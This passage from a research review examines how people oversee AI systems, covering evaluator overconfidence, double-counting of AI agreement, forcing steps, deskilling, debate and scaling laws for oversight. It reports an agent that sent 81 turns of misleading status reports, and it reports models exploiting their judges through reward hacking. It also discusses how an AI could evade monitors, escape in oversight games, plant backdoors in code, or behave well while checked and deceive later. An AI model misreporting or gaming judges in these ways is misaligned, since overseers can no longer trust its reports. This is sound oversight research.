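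People with AI would also have lost more money than people without it. In the experiment with reminders, people without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, which would have lost them about three cents over the six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, for a loss of about 36 cents. Under these payments, answering makes sense only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

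Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. But a lower threshold alone would lead people to give more answers in which they had little confidence, whereas average confidence more than doubled. The participants may have kept the same threshold and believed that they now knew the answer. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Telling an evaluator that she is free to decline would help if she felt pressure to answer, but it would do little if she thought she knew the answer.

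The experiments also can't show the net effect of using AI, because the researchers deliberately chose questions it got wrong. In the experiment with reminders, people with neither AI nor money at stake got 28% right and 40% wrong. They would have had a better balance of right answers over wrong ones if they had copied an AI that was right more than 44% of the time. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were often correct on these films, though all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether AI reduces "I don't know" answers as much when it is usually right. Capraro told IBM Think that people seemed to be handing over the judgement altogether instead of weighing a second opinion, but the work had not been peer reviewed at the time.

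Other studies have found that outside help makes people overestimate what they know. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. According to ETV Bharat's *Less Accurate, More Confident* (2026), participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. Fisher, Goddu and Keil found a similar effect in 2015 among people who had searched the internet, who overrated how well they could explain things.

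A month-long study at the MIT Media Lab tested how well people judge news after they lose a chatbot's help. In three sessions, 67 people judged news items alone, judged them again after discussing them with a chatbot, and then judged new items without it. Some participants got worse at judging items unaided the more they used the chatbot. This is a loss of skill rather than a firmer mistaken belief, but someone who still feels as capable as she did with the chatbot will have no reason to ask for help.

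### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose our transit evaluator thinks the recommended design is better, mainly because of its ridership forecast, and puts the odds at 3:1, or 75%. Her assistant also gives that design odds of 3:1. If the two had relied on unrelated evidence, she should multiply their odds, which gives 9:1, or 90%. But the assistant read the same forecast on page 41, so its agreement adds no evidence and she should stay at 75%. If she multiplies the odds anyway, and does so again after asking another copy of the assistant, she will reach 27:1, or 96%, with no new evidence.

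Researchers call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws on experiments by Enke and Zimmermann, who found that people make it systematically when they combine information from several sources. The paper also mentions theoretical work in which a persuader exploits this mistake to manipulate beliefs. An AI system trained to win approval might do the same by presenting one weak fact in several forms.

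Sky News Arabia reported that on 30 November 2026 MIT announced a framework for predicting when this and other biases make AI help harmful. In one hypothetical example, a radiologist makes a wrong diagnosis and treats the AI's agreement as an independent check. The underlying research appears to be *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors and main result match the announcement.

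In this model, a person and an AI each hold some of the available clues, and each adds up their clues into a log-odds score, the natural logarithm of the odds. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the two are equally well informed, a perfect reasoner gives each score a weight of 1/(1 + λ). In the transit example, each score is ln 3, or about 1.10. With no overlap, both weights are 1 and the total is 2.20, a probability of 90%. With complete overlap, both weights are 1/2 and the total is 1.10, or 75%. If the person already has half of the AI's clues, the probability is about 81%.

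Double counting can also change which answer she prefers. Suppose she has ten equally useful clues and the AI has five of the same ten. If she adds the AI's score to her own, she counts five clues twice and the other five once. If her accuracy alone would be 75%, this mistake lowers it to about 74% by Kong and colleagues' formula. The loss is small because she still has good information, though she weighs it badly. The mistake distorts her confidence more than it reduces her accuracy, so a supervisor who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice the problem.

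The model also includes trust, a multiplier that a person applies to the AI's score. Distrust limits the damage when the AI repeats what she already knows. In the transit example, at a trust of 0.285, the assistant's agreement would raise her confidence from 75% to about 80%, instead of 90%. But the same distrust makes her judgment worse when the AI has information she lacks.

To test the model, Kong and colleagues used data from ChatBench, an earlier study in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person gave an answer and a confidence level, saw a reply from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b (both 2024 models), and answered again. The analysis covered 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people.

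AI help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, although people gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 times the weight it deserved. Kong and colleagues could rule out that people completely ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, but could not tell how much of it people noticed. They estimated that people already had only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's. The overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. ChatBench was therefore poorly suited to detecting double counting, and the test gives little direct evidence that double counting harmed anyone.

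When a person and GPT-4o disagreed, Kong and colleagues replaced the person's final choice with the answer that was more likely to be right according to a statistical rule. This raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. For Llama, the same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, perhaps because people could judge the quality of Llama's reasoning, which the rule could not take into account. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) says that adjusting people's trust improved joint performance by 2.6 percentage points, but no participant received such an adjustment.

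Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study followed the AI far too much, while ChatBench participants followed it too little. Both results could be right. The film questions were obscure and few people had their own answer to defend, whereas ChatBench participants had just committed to an answer and would have had to change it. The AI was also wrong about nearly everything in the first study and right most of the time in the second, so the same moderate trust would have seemed too high in the first and too low in the second.

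Research on experts provides better evidence for double counting. Moehring, who has run experiments with radiologists and fact-checkers, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy in 2025 that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. This overlap is common in radiology, because the radiologist and the AI usually use the same scan.

Overseers of AI agents face a similar problem when they read a long series of progress reports. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A person reading those reports would see 81 consistent statements, all based on one mistaken belief.

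The evidence against that belief was in the agent's own log, and this seems to be common. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read the records of 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the model found evidence against the agent's error that had appeared before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The study had no human overseers, so we can't tell from it how often people would have noticed the evidence.

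### Skilled defence of an earlier belief

Better reasoning could correct double counting, but it may also make some beliefs harder to correct, which is more worrying. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* with 1,111 American adults. One problem gave the results of a made-up trial of a skin cream. Of 298 patients who used the cream, 223 got better, and of 128 who didn't, 107 got better. Only 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but people may conclude that the cream works because 223 is larger than 107.

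Other participants saw the same numbers as a study of whether crime fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also switched the labels for some people, so that the numbers supported the opposite conclusion. More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, their skill helped mostly when the correct reading suited their politics, and liberals and conservatives disagreed most when they were good with numbers. Kahan and colleagues suggest that numerate people accept the tempting answer if they like it and work out the percentages if they don't.

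Later work casts doubt on this. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative sample of Americans. The rival view is that people mostly go wrong because they think too little. In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), Pennycook and Rand found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were better at telling false headlines from true ones, even when the headlines suited their politics.

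Prior knowledge, rather than bias, might also explain some of the original result. Someone who has read a lot about gun laws may have good reason to doubt a single table that contradicts what they've read. If numerate people have also read more, they might resist the table more strongly without being any more biased. An experimenter who sees only the final answer can't easily tell whether a prior belief is well founded or merely convenient.

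In Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment, people with better numeracy were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), though numeracy did not predict the results in the fuller statistical models. These findings give no sign that better numeracy makes people less accurate. But few people have strong feelings about Lojban, so the experiment could hardly have detected the effect that Kahan and colleagues described.

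The case for teaching AI evaluators to reason better is therefore stronger than the case against it. The danger is greatest on questions where an evaluator has something to defend, such as whether a system she helped to build is safe. An AI assistant might also supply the skill she lacks. Someone who would never have worked out the percentages herself can ask it for every weakness in a table she dislikes, and never ask about the tables she likes. None of these studies of political reasoning gave participants such an assistant.

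### Telling entrenchment from justified confidence

Good evidence should make people more confident, so rising confidence isn't in itself a bad sign. Researchers with an answer key can check whether evaluators become more confident in the AI's right answers and less confident in its wrong ones. Ordinary oversight has no answer key, but one can still examine what the evaluators' confidence depends on.

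| What to check | Justified confidence | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| The reason she gives for being surer | A fact that would be surprising if the answer were wrong | Details that would be true either way, or the AI's agreement |
| A second AI agrees, using the same sources | Her confidence barely changes | Her confidence rises as if the second AI had done its own research |
| She receives a true fact that counts against the answer | Her confidence falls, more so for a stronger fact | She dismisses the fact, or checks it much harder than the facts she liked |
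| Some questions have no answer in the material | She says "I don't know" | She gives the AI's answer with her usual confidence |
| The AI argues for the opposite answer to half the evaluators | Both halves move towards the same answer | Each half becomes surer of the answer it saw |

The last test is the most informative, and its results can be used to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the AI's choice of side. Suppose evaluators start at 50% for answer A. Those who hear the AI argue for A end at 80%, and those who hear it argue for B end at 25%. The average is 52.5%, so the evidence moved people only 2.5 points towards A, while the AI's choice of side moved them 27.5 points towards the answer it defended. Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions were close to such a test, and people in them also mostly moved towards whichever answer the consultant defended.

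It can still be sensible to move towards the view of an AI that is usually right, so a large effect of the AI's choice shows dependence but doesn't prove entrenchment. To test for entrenchment, the researchers need to tell evaluators that the AI argued for a side it had been assigned. Evaluators who had simply trusted its record should then move back towards 50%. Those who stay at 80% or 25% now hold the belief independently of their trust in the AI, and telling them that the AI was unreliable will no longer be enough to correct it.

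## Changing how the evaluator works: order of steps, feedback and practice

An evaluator may become harder to mislead without any change in what her assistant shows her. She can write down her own answer before she sees the AI's, find out how often the AI has been wrong, or practise on cases with known answers. The first two methods have had mixed results in trials.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

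A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three of them with a simulated AI adviser. The first made people answer, then let them change their answer after seeing the suggestion. The second delayed the suggestion for 30 seconds, and the third showed it only to people who clicked a button.

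The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The adviser explained its suggestions. It identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals and suggested replacing a different one in the rest.

| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
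| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With a forcing step, people caught more than three times as many of the adviser's mistakes, though they still did far worse on those questions than people who had no adviser. Their overall accuracy barely changed. Judging by the figures, when the adviser was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations alone and about 67% with a forcing step. Because most suggestions were right, this small loss cancelled out most of the large gain on the wrong ones. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 75%.

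The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Participants who liked and trusted the adviser more did worse when it was wrong. A company that let its reviewers choose the procedure they preferred might therefore end up with a less effective one.

Later trials are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, especially among people low in "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a hint of the same pattern. In their study, forcing steps helped both groups find the right ingredient to replace, but only people high in need for cognition clearly improved at the harder task of also choosing the best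 replacement.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when asked.

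One group of physicians formed a view before seeing the AI's answer, but this didn't improve their performance. In the final block, when the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. These figures come from Neely's essay, which gives no margin of error, and need confirming against the journal article. If the two groups were equal in size, each had only 24 physicians, so the 13-point gap could be partly due to chance.

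### How committing first can fix a mistake in place

People who have given an answer tend to keep it, whether or not it is right. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, people whose first answer was right kept it in 80% of the cases where the AI wrongly disagreed. People whose first answer was wrong also rarely changed it when the AI correctly disagreed.

Suppose our evaluator would get 70 of 100 two-choice questions right by herself, the AI gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 38 questions, and the AI is right on 24 of those. Suppose also that she sides with the AI in 60% of the disagreements if she sees its answer first, but in only 20% if she commits to her own answer first, and that she can't tell in either case which disagreements the AI has got right. Committing first then lowers her accuracy from 76% to 72% but doubles the share of the AI's errors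 she catches, from 28% to 56%. That may be worthwhile for someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, but not for a doctor who needs the right diagnosis.

Another way to handle disagreements is to give the decision to someone who hasn't already judged the case. *Beyond AI advice* recommends that a person and the AI judge each case separately, and that a second person decide only the cases where they disagree. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, because the tiebreakers had no earlier answer to defend and tended to confirm the AI when it was right.

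The AI gave no good advice in the final block, so resistance to good advice can't explain what happened to the physicians. According to Neely, the researchers had also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. A physician who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's may have relied on a misleading cue, seen the AI give the same wrong answer, and taken its agreement as confirmation. A physician who saw the AI's answer first had no earlier judgement for it to confirm. This is only a guess, and testing it would require comparing the physicians' first answers with their final ones.

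### Learning from the assistant's record

An evaluator who knew how often the AI had misled her could adjust her trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. One asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles every day was half its day-ten size (day nine).

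In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions and rated their confidence. Each then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers had told the model to defend a particular answer as persuasively as it could. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time, half the time, or never, depending on the student. After each conversation, the student learned the correct answer. On the fifth question, which the student had been very unsure about, the model always argued against her original answer.

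Students noticed when their assistant had been wrong on all four earlier questions. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for an assistant that had always been right. Yet 61% of them accepted its answer on the fifth question. People as unsure as these students would switch about 40% of the time by chance, and the assistant was right on about half of these last questions, so following it wasn't always a mistake. But the conversations didn't help students overall. Across all three groups, accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, while average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

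In the second experiment, students didn't learn the correct answers. The third experiment used both versions. Its last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so accepting the assistant's answer meant giving up a correct one. The third experiment also included a version in which the assistant stated an answer without any conversation.

| Last question, and form of advice | Students told the correct answers? | Followed an assistant that had always been right | Followed an assistant that had always been wrong |
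|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confidently right, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confidently right, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Student confidently right, one-line answer | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Student confidently right, one-line answer | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record had no significant effect on how often students followed it on the last question. This is worrying for oversight because people mostly ask an AI about things they can't check themselves.

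Feedback protected students when the assistant had a bad record, but made them easier to mislead when it had a good one. An assistant that had been right four times talked 67% of students out of a correct answer they had been confident in, compared with 38% when they couldn't see its record. An AI system that behaved well while people were checking it and deceived them later would benefit from this effect.

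The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, with human advisers. On the first question, before either had a record, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. On the last question, an AI that had always been right persuaded people 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. Human advisers gained little from a good record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in an AI mostly starts high and falls when they see it make mistakes.

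All these participants had committed to an answer before the conversations, so deciding first isn't enough protection against an AI that argues well. It seems to work better against a bare recommendation. In the third experiment, 17% gave up a confident right answer because of a one-line message, compared with 42% after a conversation.

People were also less likely to be talked out of a right answer when they were more confident in it. In a pooled analysis of 677 disagreements with an AI, the estimated chance that the AI would talk someone out of a right answer was 82% if they were 50% confident and 60% if they were 90% confident. Our transit evaluator has no strong view about the passenger count on page 41, so writing down her view first might do little to protect her.

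Employers could instead tell evaluators how often the AI is wrong. In a medical task, Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings reduced the influence of the AI's mistakes, and that stating its risk of error worked better than stating its accuracy. But a warning may fade as people see the AI being right. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, a theoretical paper that has not been peer reviewed, expresses perceived reliability as

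(κρ₀ + *m*) / (κ + *n*),

where ρ₀ is the reliability someone was told, κ is the number of observed answers that this statement is worth to her, and *m* of the *n* answers she has seen were right. If she is told that the AI is right 80% of the time and κ is 10, then after 40 right answers in a row she will think it is right 96% of the time. The formula describes an assumption and hasn't been fitted to data here, but it shows why one warning on the first day may not be enough.

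People also need to see their mistakes to learn from them. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made the automatic checks fail. When faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it.

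Neely suggests planting known errors in the work reviewers check and measuring how many they catch. Telling reviewers which errors they missed would also give them some of the feedback that everyday oversight lacks. They might still not learn from it, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that even physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The planted errors would also need to resemble the ones the AI makes, or reviewers would get good at finding errors it doesn't tend to make.

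### Training the evaluator

In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tried to improve people's calibration by giving them detailed feedback over 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements each. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it carried over to some related tasks but not to others.

People can also learn to consider the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked people reading death penalty studies whether they would have judged a study equally good if its results had gone the other way. This reduced bias more than telling people to be fair. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in a series of forecasting tournaments on world events.

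Participants in these three studies weren't judging AI output, and calibration training has shown limited transfer, so the same benefits may not extend to evaluating AI. Forecasters also have time to gather evidence and usually have no persuasive assistant arguing for one answer. An evaluator could easily ask herself the question about the opposite result when an AI cites a study she likes, but a trial would need to show that this makes her catch more of the AI's errors.

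According to Trattner, media-literacy lessons and similar measures help people respond better to false claims, but where researchers have measured how long the effects last, they faded within weeks or months. By contrast, people who learned rules for judging claims about medical treatments, in school lessons or from a podcast, still did better a year later. Even people who know a rule may not notice that a new case calls for it, so evaluators probably need to practise on varied examples.

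Long experience reduces the errors people make when an AI's suggestion is wrong, but doesn't eliminate them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right on 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct and on 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right on 82.3% and 45.5%, respectively.

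A useful trial of direct enhancement, whether by drugs, brain stimulation or a brain–computer interface, would have to measure how many of an AI's mistakes the evaluator catches, because a higher score on a memory or attention test wouldn't show that she catches more.

### Whether long use erodes the skill of checking

Evaluators can also lose skills through lack of practice if the AI does most of the thinking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. It applies what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is to take over when it fails. The paper adds that an overseer's worsening judgements may become training data, which would pass her errors on to the next version of the AI.

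This position paper draws on several kinds of evidence. For instance, one person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. Such reports are a reason for concern, but they don't measure how much skill anyone has lost.

The measured effects are mostly of people learning less than they might have, rather than losing skills they already had. Trattner describes a randomised experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot. On a later exam without the chatbot, they did worse than students who had practised without one. In another experiment, management consultants did data-science tasks better while they had GPT-4, but afterwards knew no more than colleagues who had used ordinary online resources. A preprint reports similarly reduced learning in programming.

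The evidence that people lose existing skills is weaker. One study found a decline in colonoscopy performance, but it didn't use random assignment, so something else may have caused the decline. Trattner cites a month-long study of news claims, which appears to be the MIT Media Lab study from the previous section. It had no comparison group, so the later news items could have been harder. Most of these studies also tested whether people could do the task themselves. That ability probably matters for checking an AI's work, but it isn't the same as the error-catching rate.

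Some ways of using AI seem to avoid this harm to learning. In the mathematics experiment, the harm largely disappeared when the chatbot gave hints instead of answers. In three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), people judged the nutrients in meals with help from an AI. They learned from its explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they decided first and then saw its recommendation and explanation, they learned no more than from being told whether they were right. Deciding first may therefore protect a judgement without teaching the person much.

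Trattner argues that checking can also be practice. In the theory, evaluators learn a rule mainly by trying to apply it, even if they get it wrong, as long as they receive a correct explanation afterward. Suppose an evaluator judges 40 claims that call for the same rule, and she learns only a tenth as much from a claim she doesn't check as from one she does. If she copies the AI's verdict on 30 and checks 10, she learns as much as she would from 13 checks. If she has to check all 40, she learns about three times as much.

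One way to make the evaluator check is to ask her a question that the AI's verdict doesn't answer. If the AI says there is insufficient evidence for a claim about a sports drink, an evaluator who trusts it can copy that verdict. She could instead be asked which change to the study would alter the verdict, such as testing adults who rarely exercise instead of trained athletes. To answer, she has to work out whether the people in the study resemble those the claim is about. For the transit report, she could be asked which change in how the planners counted passengers would reverse the recommendation.

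The theory also predicts that an assistant known to make mistakes can teach people more than one that is always right, because people check it more often. So far, Trattner has explored these predictions only in simulations. They also depend on people receiving a correct explanation after every claim, which nobody can supply for work beyond all the available experts. Evaluators would have to practise on cases with known answers and hope that the rules they learn still apply to the rest.

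## Whether the help still works as AI systems grow stronger

A trial of an assistant or training course for evaluators shows how well they oversee one model. The next model will probably be right more often, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to find. Its developers may also have trained it on the evaluators' verdicts. Experiments with people cover parts of this problem. The experiments that most systematically vary the gap in ability between evaluator and overseen model use AI models as evaluators, so their results may not carry over to people.

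### When the AI is better than the person

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

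Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Adding the AI improved on people's performance when they were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one of the studies, people did several tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. They identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 photographs. They identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they changed more of its right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to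 trust the AI.

These results compare different tasks, and nobody followed the same evaluators as their AI improved. Still, teams fell short on tasks where the AI outperformed people, and a stronger AI will outperform people on more tasks. Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest would produce a similar decline.

Later language models might change this. The AI systems in the early experiments mostly gave a prediction, which a person then accepted or rejected. A language model can also answer questions about its reasoning, find sources or take over part of the work, any of which might help a person check it, although it can argue for its mistakes too.

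Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI and used AI agents to find and analyse the studies. By 26 October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison. The intervals from the two analyses overlap, so we can't conclude that teams have got worse, but generative AI doesn't seem to have removed the shortfall.

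Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though other features of those experiments could explain this. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the data may be wrong. Both analyses measure overall performance, sometimes including speed or creative quality, so a team that scores below the AI alone may still catch some of the AI's worst mistakes.

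### A formula for unequal players

How quickly would oversight fail as the gap widened? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games in which AI models played every part. A "Guard" tries to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it. Each model gets an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength that comes from chess, for each role. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

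p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard wins 50% of the time against a Houdini with the same rating, 24% against one rated 200 points higher, and 9% against one rated 400 points higher.

A second part of the model relates these ratings to general capability. Below some level, an AI system can't play the game, so its rating stays flat. Above that level, its rating rises in a straight line until further capability brings no benefit. The slope can differ between the roles, and if the Houdini's is steeper, oversight gets harder even when both sides upgrade to better AI systems.

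A weak overseer might do better by working in stages, checking a slightly stronger AI, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Suppose that a Guard has a 200-point rating advantage over a Houdini of equal general capability, and that each extra point of capability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. If the AI to be overseen is 500 points more capable than the first Guard, it has a 300-point advantage in the game, and direct oversight succeeds 15% of the time.

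With an intermediate AI halfway between them, the Guard is only 50 points behind at each stage and wins 43% of the time. Both stages have to succeed, which happens 18% of the time. Adding a third stage lowers this to 16%, so the best plan in this example still fails 82% of the time.

Engels and colleagues applied the method to four games, using the best number of stages for each. For a target 400 points more capable than the first overseer, they estimated these chances of success:

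| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who chose at random would be right half the time. It is more encouraging that stronger models were better judges on the main set of debate questions, and that stronger debaters were no harder to judge. But in Backdoor Code, greater capability helped attackers more than defenders.

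The games are a limited stand-in for human evaluators. The Guard improves because a stronger model replaces it at each stage, whereas a person doesn't become more capable when a company releases a new model. A person could be the first Guard but would have to rely on AI overseers for every later stage. Nobody measured a person's rating in any of the games.

The researchers also instructed the models to be deceptive, and a model that had learned deception in training might behave differently. Their calculation treats the stages as independent, although one compromised overseer could affect all the later ones. The scale of general capability comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, so it partly measures what people approve of. Applying this analysis to human oversight would require measuring how often similar evaluators catch errors, with and without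 help, when they oversee several models of increasing strength.

### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

Debate has helped AI judges in some experiments but not others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a pattern in when it helps. In its version of debate, a model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for its solution. A critic, played by the same model, agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

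The table shows changes in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions equally.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
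| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and the first one halves to 7.3 points if the judge gets simpler instructions. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic told right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge did alone. The judges also checked what the critic told them, and approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single critique would have worked about as well as a full debate.

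In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic was present. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases under consultancy, compared with 16–31% under debate.

As AI systems improve, a critic is more likely to know something the judge doesn't, but the judge may also find the critic's claims harder to check. A wider gap between them could therefore help or hurt. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, and the three that benefited were also the most capable, so capability alone might explain the result. Before giving human evaluators a critic, a company could measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the evaluators do alone, and whether the evaluators check its claims. We can't predict from the experiment how people would score on either measure.

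### Debate as a training method for an AI judge

A model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could limit this. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human evaluator.

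Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and its reward as critic was the share of unfavourable votes. Neither version used the correct answers in training, so the researchers could use them to test what the model had learned.

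Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate with a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and accuracy close to its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

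The benefit depended on limiting the critic's length. In early trials without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others in which accuracy rose but models exploited the judge more. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their own judge, letting the first side reply to the critic made up for part of the loss.

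An earlier experiment, reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also favoured debate. Training the debaters made AI judges about four points more accurate, while training the consultants did not improve the judges' accuracy.

Debate training may protect a weaker AI judge without protecting a human evaluator. Unlike a person, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shares much of its design and training with the model it judged, and the mathematics problems had definite answers. Carro and colleagues also found that people and AI judges could respond quite differently to debates on the same questions.

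### Training on people's approval

The corresponding evidence with people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which measured how well people judged the work of two small open models, each with seven billion parameters, before and after the models were trained for approval. Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages, and Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

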